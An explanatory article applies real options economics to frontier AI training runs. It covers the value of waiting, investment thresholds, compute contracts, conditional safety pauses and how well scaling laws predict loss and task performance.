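# Real options and conditional pauses in frontier AI training

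## Real options, frontier training runs and conditional pauses

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business or policy step later, such as starting, delaying, expanding or abandoning a project. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. In 1977 the economist Stewart Myers applied the idea to companies, arguing that a firm's opportunities to grow have a value of their own, like call options. Economists have since applied it to oil fields, drug development and power stations. It also fits frontier training runs, which train models meant to match or exceed the most capable existing ones, because these runs are expensive and nobody fully knows beforehand what the resulting model will earn or what harm it could do. The same analysis bears on the policy question of whether AI developers should promise in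 advance to stop if safety conditions fail.

### Where the value of an option comes from

The right to delay an investment is worth money only under three conditions, which *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) traces to work from the 1970s. The project must involve a sunk cost, which the investor cannot recover if the project stops. Its returns must be uncertain, and some of that uncertainty must be resolved over time. The investor must also have some freedom over when to start.

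Sunk costs are common because most equipment suits only one industry. Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a steel plant can make only steel, so when demand for steel falls, its owner can sell it only to other steel companies, which face the same fall in demand. Even computers, which many industries can use, resell for well below their purchase price. It is less certain that a firm can choose when to invest, because it may have to move quickly to keep a rival from taking the market. Pindyck still thinks that delay is at least feasible in most cases.

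When all three conditions hold, a firm that invests gives up its option to wait (Pindyck says investing "kills" the option), and the value of that option should be counted as a cost of investing. The textbook rule is wrong in these cases because it omits that cost. Under that rule, a firm invests whenever the net present value is positive, meaning that the expected returns, discounted to today, exceed the cost of the investment.

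Waiting resolves only some kinds of uncertainty. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates technical uncertainty, about how much time, effort and material a project will take, from uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials. A firm resolves technical uncertainty only by doing the work, but it learns about prices whether or not it has started. A developer therefore can't learn whether a new training method works at scale until somebody tries it. Waiting does help with outside matters, such as what customers will pay, what a rival's model can do, or whether safety researchers elsewhere solve a problem.

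Trigeorgis's *Real Options* illustrates several kinds of real options with an oil company that holds a one-year lease on undeveloped land. The lease gives the company an option to defer. It can watch the oil price for a year and drill only if the price rises enough. The company can also stage the project, which means dividing it into steps and deciding after each one whether to continue. It pays first for exploration, then for roads, then for a processing plant, and each payment buys the right to make the next. If the company designs the plant with room to grow, it has an option to expand if prices turn out high. It can also abandon the field permanently at any time and sell the equipment.

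An AI developer has rough equivalents of all of these. It can put off a run, test its methods on small models first, train a larger version of a model that did well, or stop a disappointing run and use the chips for something else. Deferring and staging both postpone the big commitment, but staging also involves spending money to learn things that the developer wouldn't find out just by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice for companies that adopt AI and finds that a pilot project is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds the pilot's cost.

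Tewari also repeats a warning from the management literature that not every decision made in steps is a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a genuine choice when the time comes. A developer that would go ahead whatever its trial runs showed has no real option, even if it holds many review meetings.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can spend $5 billion on a frontier run. The model succeeds and returns $10 billion with probability 0.6, or disappoints and returns $1 billion with probability 0.4. The developer can start the run now or wait a year, by which time it will know which case it faces. It discounts the future at 10% a year, so a dollar next year is worth 1/1.1 dollars today.

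Running now is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 − 5 = $1.40 billion.

That is positive, and the textbook rule would have the developer start. If it waits, it runs only in the good case, and the project is worth

0.6 × (10 − 5) / 1.1 = $2.73 billion.

The value of waiting is how much more a project is worth if the developer may delay it than if the developer must start it now or never. Here it is $1.33 billion. The table shows the figures for each case in billions of dollars at today's value.

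| Plan | Good case (0.6) | Bad case (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | +5.00 | −4.00 | 1.40 |
| Wait a year, run only in the good case | +4.55 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Wait a year, run in either case | +4.55 | −3.64 | 1.27 |

The whole gain from waiting comes from avoiding the bad case, a 0.4 chance of losing $4 billion, or $1.60 billion on average. Waiting also delays the $3.00 billion of expected profit from the good case by a year, which reduces its value by $0.27 billion. The net gain is therefore $1.33 billion. It depends on the developer being free to cancel the run after waiting. As the last row of the table shows, a developer that waits and then runs regardless ends up with less than if it had started at once.

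Small changes to the example make running now worth more than waiting. If the disappointing model returned $6 billion, the developer would want to run in both cases, and waiting would only lower the project's value from $3.40 billion to $3.09 billion. If the developer could instead give up a disappointing model after a year and get its $5 billion back, the cost would no longer be sunk, and running now would be worth $2.82 billion, slightly more than waiting. Pindyck's 1990 paper describes a factory with the same structure as the original example. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $100 now and, from next year, for either $150 or $50 with equal probability. Building at once is worth $300, and waiting a year is worth $386.

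Two assumptions in the example favour waiting: that a year's delay removes the uncertainty at no charge, and that no rival takes the market in the meantime. An AI developer cannot safely make either assumption.

### The steps of a frontier run

The $5 billion in the example is best read as the cost of a whole development effort, because it is well above the estimates for any single run. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts data from the research organisation Epoch AI showing that, as of July 2026, the costliest run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models.

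Such an effort starts with computing power, which developers buy or rent years ahead and which is the hardest financial step to reverse. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front and then only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so an owner has spent most of the money before any model begins training. Renting need not be more flexible. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports from an amended filing that it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches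 them and fails to fix the breach.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are looser. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and either party may leave on 90 days' notice. This gives each company an option to abandon. The two companies have since enlarged the deal, and according to Zinner, the notice clause now applies only after fixed periods that end in early 2027.

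A developer that owes minimum payments saves little cash by halting a run, but it keeps the computing power and can use it to serve customers or rent it out. SpaceX, for example, trains its Grok 5 model at the same site where it leases capacity to Anthropic. The cost of a halt is therefore the difference between what the chips would earn in training and what they would earn in their next best use. That difference could be large. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If the research capacity had been switched to serving customers, they may well not have wanted all of it at once.

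Developers next run small trials. They train models at various sizes to see which ideas work, generate artificial training data, and build some models that they never release. Each trial is cheap to stop, but together they take most of the research computing budget. Denain and Wu find the same pattern at two Chinese companies, where final runs accounted for only 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai) of that spending. Developers can't recover the money, but the results help them decide whether to go further, which is the purpose of staging.

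The final run has two parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. Developers save copies of the model along the way, so they can halt a run and resume it later. They cannot recover the computing time already used, and delay has drawbacks, but stopping loses less than the word "abandon" suggests because the saved copies preserve the earlier training.

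Then the developer's own staff start to use the model, often before anyone outside does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses evidence from the company's own work to assess how much AI is speeding up AI development. Internal use risks little money, but if the model writes code or finds research ideas that go into its successor, switching it off afterwards does not remove them.

Releasing a model is only partly reversible. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can cut off access, but it cannot undo what users have already done or take back what they have copied. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, nobody can recall them.

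A developer's money becomes hard to recover early in the project, when it signs contracts for computing power, but the consequences for everyone else become hard to undo only once people use the model. A pause just before release is therefore too late to save most of the money, though it may still prevent most of the harm.

### What a conditional pause is

A conditional pause halts training or deployment when a stated condition is met and ends when another is. These observable conditions are called triggers. For instance, a pause might start when a test shows that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and end when safeguards withstand outside attack. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, and dropped the promise in February 2026.

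Unlike a conditional pause, an unconditional moratorium stops work for a fixed time, or indefinitely, regardless of what anyone learns in the meantime. A delayed release postpones only deployment and doesn't restrict training. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model capable of finding more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

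Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily halting it. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a statement calling for pacing, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he wants capabilities to grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and that he expects progress "will still seem fast". Other major developers backed him, while policymakers struggled to agree, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as a commitment to accept outside evaluators by itself, but to do the rest of pacing only if the whole industry does.

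Of these measures, the conditional pause is closest to a real option because what happens depends on new information. But a developer that has promised to pause gives up an option holder's freedom to choose how to respond. Suppose the developer in the example learns that it faces the good case, but a safety trigger then forces it to wait another year. The delay reduces the present value of its $5 billion profit to $4.55 billion, and the developer gets nothing in return.

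### Who holds the option

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The developer counts its own revenue and costs, and in the example it can lose at most $4 billion. Society, meaning everyone whom the model may affect, can lose far more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The developer's bad case includes only a model that sells poorly and leaves out such harm, which even a model that sells very well could cause.

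Society may therefore gain from waiting when the developer does not. Economists use the term quasi-option value for society's gain from postponing an irreversible choice while information arrives. But waiting is not always better for society. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, each year of waiting means lost lives as well as lost profit.

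Society cannot exercise an option directly, but governments can do so through law, and they have their own aims and information. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. The government decided when access would stop, and Anthropic bore the commercial cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) allows for both voluntary and compulsory restraint, writing that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

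Being able to predict a training run's results can reduce the value of waiting. If the developer in the example could learn today, at no cost, which case it faced, the project would be worth 0.6 × 5 = $3.00 billion at once, and the developer would have no reason to wait. Developers can make some predictions using scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from its size, data and computing power. But a formula that predicts loss may not predict what the model will earn or what harm it could do if misused.

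A developer with a real option to pause will do so without any promise whenever pausing is in its interest. A promise to pause therefore changes its conduct only when it would rather continue, which is also when it has the most to gain from breaking the promise.

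## How the value of waiting is calculated

In the $5 billion example, waiting one year removes all the uncertainty. The value of a real project usually keeps changing with prices, customers and competing products, so a firm that waits a year then faces much the same choice again and needs a rule for when to stop waiting.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982, published 1986) set out the rule that became standard. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) extended the theory to whole industries and to government policy.

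### The threshold

A firm can pay a fixed sunk cost, I, at any time to get a project worth V, the present value of the project's expected earnings. The firm knows V today but not what it will be next year, because V follows a random walk in percentage terms (geometric Brownian motion). In each short period, V grows by an expected percentage, plus or minus a random percentage that is independent of earlier ones. The volatility, σ, measures the size of these random changes. At σ = 0.2, V has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within 20% of its expected level a year from now.

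The option never expires and the odds never change, so the firm's decision depends only on V and not on the date. Its best policy is to wait until V reaches a threshold, V*, and then pay I at once:

V* = I × β/(β − 1),

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²].

Here r is the risk-free interest rate and δ is the cost of delay, the annual rate at which the project loses value while the firm waits. Both are continuous rates, so δ = 0.5 means a loss of 39% over a year, and a loss of half corresponds to δ = 0.69. As long as δ is above zero, β is greater than 1. That makes β/(β − 1) greater than 1 too, so the firm should wait until the project is worth more than it costs.

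Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain why by comparing the firm to a shop setting a price. A higher price earns more per sale but loses customers. In the same way, a higher threshold brings a larger profit, V − I, but the firm has to wait longer for it. If the project is worth V₀ today, then a dollar that arrives when its value first reaches V is worth (V₀/V)^β now. Raising the threshold by 1% therefore reduces the present value of each dollar by about β%. The firm picks the V that maximises

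(V − I) × (V₀/V)^β,

and the maximum is where V = β(V − I), which rearranges to the formula for V*.

With r = δ = 0.04 and σ = 0.2, the expression under the square root is 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, so β = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and V* is twice I. A developer facing a $5 billion cost would therefore wait until the run was worth $10 billion. Suppose the run is currently worth $6.4 billion, the same as the expected return in the earlier example. Starting now would earn $1.40 billion, while waiting for $10 billion is worth $5 billion × 0.64² = $2.05 billion today. The value of waiting already includes the chance that the run never becomes worth $10 billion and the developer never starts, which is 36% for a risk-neutral investor.

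The option's value is not very sensitive to the exact threshold. In this example, the option is worth $1.82 billion with a threshold of either $7.5 billion or $15 billion. With a threshold of $20 billion it is worth $1.54 billion, which is still more than the value of starting now. McDonald (1998) found more generally, in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, that waiting too long usually loses less value than investing too soon, and that the worst choice is to invest as soon as V equals I. For a project with a best threshold of 1.63 times its cost, any threshold between 1.35 and 2.12 times its cost kept at least 90% of the option's value. A firm may therefore lose little by using a crude rule of thumb, such as demanding a 20% return.

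### What volatility and the cost of delay do

The table shows V*/I, the value a project must reach as a multiple of its cost, when r = 0.04.

| Cost of delay, δ | Value lost in a year | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 2.00 | 2.43 | 3.41 | 6.70 |
| 0.04 | 4% | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 0.08 | 8% | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.39 | 2.28 |
| 0.50 | 39% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
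| 0.69 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.12 |

Higher volatility raises the threshold in every row. A firm that waits can invest if the value rises and walk away if it falls, so wider swings make its option more valuable, and investing means giving up that option. This is true even if the firm doesn't dislike risk. In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell and became harder to predict. Pindyck uses the effect of volatility to explain why oil companies then paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to drill, but spent less on developing oil fields.

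Zhao notes in *Real Options and Environmental Economics* that higher volatility (σ) may make investment more or less likely. It raises the threshold for investing, but it also makes large upward swings that could reach that threshold more common.

The cost of delay, δ, reduces the value of waiting. Pindyck compares it to the dividend on a share, which somebody who holds only an option to buy the share doesn't receive. A firm that waits may lose the cash that a finished project would already be earning, or lose customers to competitors. If δ were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest, however valuable the project became. If δ is very large, the firm's choice is to invest now or never, and the textbook rule of investing whenever V exceeds I is correct.

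For AI developers δ may be very large, because a trained model loses much of its commercial value once better ones are available. For the $5 billion run with σ = 0.4, the developer should wait until the run's value reaches $18.7 billion if δ = 0.04. If the developer instead loses 39% of the run's value for each year it waits, it should start at $5.9 billion, so the run valued at $6.4 billion is already worth starting. Waiting still has some value at this higher δ. McDonald and Siegel calculate that when a firm expects a project's value to fall by 25% over the coming year, it can still be right, at reasonable volatilities, to wait for a value up to 20% above cost.

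The effect of the interest rate r depends on what else changes with it. Pindyck holds δ fixed, so a higher r raises the threshold because postponing the payment of I saves more interest. McDonald and Siegel instead fix the growth rate of the project's value, so a higher r also raises δ, and the threshold falls. In one of their cases, it drops from 2.00 to 1.56 times cost when r rises from 2% to 5%. Their assumption seems better for a training run, because a higher interest rate does not by itself make the run's value grow faster.

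### Waiting when nothing is uncertain

One entry in the table's σ = 0 column is above 1. When δ is below r, the threshold without any uncertainty is

V* = I × r/δ,

so at r = 0.04 and δ = 0.02 the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, although it knows exactly what will happen. Waiting a year costs the firm about δV in lost value and saves it about rI in interest on money that it hasn't yet spent. For a $5 billion project worth $6 billion, the year costs $0.12 billion and saves $0.20 billion. The two amounts are equal when the project is worth $10 billion. Foresters face the same kind of problem in deciding when to cut down a growing tree.

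A falling cost gives a further reason to wait. McDonald and Siegel allow I to change over time as well as V, and show that the firm should then watch the ratio of the two. If I falls at a known rate g and nothing is uncertain, a year's wait also saves gI, and the threshold becomes

V* = I × (r + g)/δ,

or simply I if that is larger.

This applies to AI hardware because a given amount of computing gets cheaper over time. A 2022 estimate of how fast chips were improving per dollar gives g = 0.281, so a run that costs $5 billion in chips today would cost $3.8 billion next year. With r = 0.04, a developer whose run is worth exactly what it costs should wait only if δ is below 0.321, a loss of about 27% a year. If the run is worth twice its cost, δ has to be below 0.16. A developer that loses 39% a year by waiting shouldn't wait for cheaper chips.

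### The longest training run

Better hardware also affects how long a run should last. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget that wants to finish a model by a deadline, T, and must choose a starting date, S. If it starts later it can buy better chips, but it has less time to use them. The computing it gets per dollar is proportional to

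e^(gS) × (T − S),

which is greatest when T − S = 1/g. At g = 0.281 a year, the best length is about 42.6 months. To see why a longer run is wasteful, suppose the developer plans to train for five years. By starting a year later it would lose a fifth of its training time but get chips that do 32% more per dollar, and it would end up with about 6% more computing by the same deadline. For a two-year run the same delay would halve the training time, and the better chips wouldn't make up for it.

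Training methods also improve, and a developer largely fixes its method when it starts a run. Including the estimated rate of software progress, 0.541 a year, reduces the limit to 1.2 years. Including the growth of budgets as well reduces it to 6.5 months. If the developer can spend its growing budget on new chips during the run, the limit with all three trends is 10.2 months.

Epoch AI updated its estimate in 2025. It assumed that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and software by a factor of 3, which gives a limit of 8.6 months on the length of a training run, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expected them to reach the limit around May 2027, though it could not rule out any date from August 2025 to September 2029.

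*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the argument on 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, so the data contradicted only the shortest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months at the time. However, developers didn't seem to be making the trade-off the argument describes. Their chips were 2.54 years old on average and gave them about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. Longer runs didn't use worse chips than shorter ones, as they should have if developers were giving up better hardware to gain time. One reason is that new chips arrive only every year or two, so most developers couldn't have bought better ones by starting a few weeks later. Another is that chips remain useful after a run ends, so a developer can buy many of them for a short run without wasting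 the money.

The same patterns appeared among runs above 10²⁰ operations, but that cut-off was already far below frontier scale, so the evidence is weaker for the companies that spend the most. The evidence shows that the formula poorly describes how developers have chosen the length of their runs, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that very long runs waste money. Sevilla and colleagues need only that claim for an upper limit.

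The argument also gives no reason to release a model later. The deadline is fixed, so a later start doesn't postpone revenue, and the calculation doesn't include δ. A developer that follows the advice to start later trains for less time on more or better chips and finishes on the same day.

### Why only bad news gives a reason to wait

The future value of a project may turn out higher or lower than expected, but only the second possibility makes waiting worthwhile. Economists call this the bad-news principle. It comes from Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, which he published in 1983. He shows that a firm should invest if and only if the cost of delay is greater than

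(the probability that next period's news will make it regret investing) × (the expected size of the mistake if so).

This rule leaves out good news because a firm that has already invested benefits from it, and a firm that has waited can still invest when it comes. The firm that waited does better only after bad news, because it has kept its money.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, shows that the principle is consistent with the formula, even though σ widens the range of good and bad outcomes alike. He compares a firm that invests now with one that waits until profits are one step higher. Once profits reach that level, both firms earn the same. Before then, the first firm collects the lower profits, while the second puts off paying I, perhaps forever. Profits above the threshold cancel out of the comparison, so a tax on very high profits can reduce a project's value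 without changing the level of profit at which a firm should invest.

Maoz argues from this that Dixit and colleagues misdescribe the choice as one between a larger profit and an earlier one. He says their description fits a project that pays out once, but when a project pays a stream of profits, the firm is weighing the profits it would miss while waiting against the benefit of paying the cost later.

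The $5 billion example shows the difference. Its whole return arrives at once, and waiting postpones it. If the good case returned $20 billion instead of $10 billion, the value of waiting would fall from $1.33 billion to $0.78 billion, because the developer would be postponing a bigger profit. If the bad case returned nothing instead of $1 billion, the value of waiting would rise to $1.73 billion. So the hope that a model will be a huge success is never a reason to delay training it, and may be a reason to train it sooner.

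Bernanke adds that uncertainty affects the decision only if it is likely to shrink soon. In his example, a country imports energy from suppliers that have formed a cartel. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but can't convert one kind into the other. Investment may collapse while they wait to see whether the cartel survives, even though building machines looks better in each period than holding on to the resources. If they expected to learn nothing more about the cartel, they would have no reason to wait. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know whether AI will be profitable in ten years gains nothing by waiting a year if that year will bring no evidence about it.

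### Where the formula fits training runs badly

In the standard formula V moves in small steps, but the value of a training run can change suddenly when a competitor releases a better model or a government restricts sales. McDonald and Siegel consider the case where V may suddenly drop to zero. This has the same effect as adding the yearly chance of a drop to the interest rate while the project's growth between drops stays the same. If σ = 0.2 and r = δ = 0.04 initially, a 10% yearly chance of a drop lowers the threshold from 2.00 to 1.46 times cost. The threshold falls because the calculation holds today's V fixed, and V already allows for the danger to a finished project, so the added risk counts only against the firm that is still waiting. The result therefore does not contradict Bernanke's argument that possible bad news makes waiting more attractive. Partial drops and sudden rises need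 further extensions, for which a developer would have to estimate how often jumps occur and how large they are.

A random walk also has no tendency to return to a normal level. If demand for AI is temporarily high, a developer that holds out for an even higher value may miss the peak. Dixit and colleagues calculate that, at a threshold of twice the normal value, raising the threshold by 1% lowers the present value of each dollar of profit by about 2.2% under a random walk and about 8.5% if the value tends to return to normal. McDonald's finding that waiting too long costs little is also weaker in the second case, because the range of nearly optimal thresholds is narrower.

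A harder problem is that training runs have no market price. Pindyck derives the formula by imagining an investor who holds the option and bets against an asset that moves exactly in step with V, in proportions that cancel the risk. The combination must therefore earn the risk-free rate, which is why the formula contains r. An oil company can find such an asset because oil trades every day, but Pindyck warns that a new product unrelated to existing ones may have no equivalent. Shares in an AI company are a poor substitute because their price reflects all of its products, contracts and debts.

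Without such an asset, the firm can still use a formula of the same form, but it must replace r with its own discount rate, and no theory determines which rate is correct. With σ = 0.4 and no expected growth in V, a discount rate of 4% gives a threshold of 3.73 times cost, and a rate of 20% gives 1.86. The developer also has to guess σ, which an oil company can estimate from past prices. Two developers considering the same training run with the same information could therefore use the formula correctly and still disagree about whether to start.

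The formula also assumes that the firm receives information as time passes, without spending anything to get it. In a random walk, every change in V is new information, so σ measures both how uncertain the future is and how fast the firm learns about it. These can differ greatly for training runs, because waiting does not resolve technical uncertainty. A developer that set σ to reflect its full uncertainty would get a high threshold and wait for information that would never arrive, while still losing δ each year. σ should cover only what the developer would find out without starting the run.

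## What scaling laws predict and how that changes the case for waiting

Developers can often use scaling laws to predict how a large model will perform from the results of smaller ones. This lets them learn something about a frontier run without waiting and without paying for the whole run. They can forecast loss well, task performance less reliably, and revenue and dangerous capabilities poorly. How much a forecast reduces the value of waiting depends on which of these the developer is unsure about.

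### The form of a scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. No model can reduce the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

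L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model only by using less text.

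Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers the formula gives

1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937.

A developer with 100 times as much computing could make both N and D ten times larger, which gives

1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 = 1.814.

The part of the loss above E halves, from 0.247 to 0.124. This agrees with the rule in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) that this part is proportional to compute to the power −0.154 when compute is split optimally between model size and training text. The total loss falls by only 6%. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and its perplexity, the inverse of that probability, falls from 6.9 to 6.1.

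The answer also depends on whether the formula includes E. According to the same survey of scaling laws, nearly all studies that leave it out find that total loss is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05. Starting from a loss of 1.937, that rule gives 1.54 for 100 times the computing. This is below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimate for an ideal model, so the two formulas cannot both be right at that scale.

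The supply of text is another limit. Chinchilla's training already went through the web pages in its main dataset 1.24 times, so training on ten times as many tokens from the same dataset would mean going through those pages about 12 times. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar scaling on other datasets, but they expect it to hold only if the model doesn't train on the same text more than once.

### How well forecasts of loss have held

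A developer can forecast loss correctly and still spend its money badly, as the early history of scaling laws shows. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and other developers responded by training larger and larger models. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times as much computing power to make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and the amount of text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

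*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the earlier team erred by extrapolating from the early stages of training instead of from finished runs. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so the team underestimated how well a model of any given size could do with less text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules by training one model of each recommended size on the same computing budget, and their smaller model performed better. Chinchilla then beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with about the same amount of computing, by more than seven percentage points on a broad test of knowledge.

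According to the formula in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text cut the part of the loss that more size or text can reduce by about a fifth, from 0.303 for Gopher to 0.247. A developer about to train a model like Gopher in 2021 would have gained by waiting for this result or running the small experiments itself, even if it could already predict its planned model's loss accurately.

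The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve was L = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is training compute and c is a floor. It accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began but used none of its partial results, so it could have made the same forecast before deciding to start.

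OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its training method, so outsiders can't check how much the success depended on careful engineering. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested the Chinchilla formula on the original data from 2022. The formula matched the runs well when they fitted it to all of them. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for runs with up to 50 times as much compute were noticeably worse, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened.

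Their replacement models training as a noisy descent towards the bottom of a bowl. It includes the randomness that comes from processing text in batches, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out. It predicted loss well at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs they fitted it to, but their largest runs used only about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Their result is therefore good evidence that loss can be forecast at much larger scales than the fitted runs, but weaker evidence about forecasts at frontier scale.

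### Task performance

Users care whether a model can do a task, which is harder to forecast than loss. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI warned that success rates near zero are difficult or impossible to estimate, so the method doesn't work for tasks that small models almost always fail.

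Exam results from the same report show that a general improvement can affect tasks unevenly. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. But on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, slightly below GPT-3.5's 36.

Later findings differ on how often simple laws fit. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a formula that accounts for how much text the model receives with each question. The formula held over a thousandfold range of training compute, but it was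 tested only on variants of two related models.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a trained neural network instead of a single formula to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. This is compatible with the findings of Lourie and colleagues, because a flexible method can fit tasks where accuracy levels off or falls as models grow. An average error of two points is small for a developer choosing between two designs, but the error on the one task that matters for safety could still be large.

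Reinforcement learning adds another stage to forecast. In this part of post-training, the model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it so that successful attempts become more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves in which the share of the possible gain that a model has achieved is

1 / (1 + (M/C)^k).

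Here M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three separate runs gave estimates of the final success rate within about two percentage points of each other.

This extrapolation is much shorter than in pretraining. The developer had to complete half of the run to predict the other half, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. Khatri and colleagues' predictions also concerned mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems. They found that gains on these problems tended to go with gains on other tests, but their curves don't show how far the gains will carry over. Some methods that looked better in short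 runs fell behind in long ones, so a developer has to compare the fitted curves and not just the early scores.

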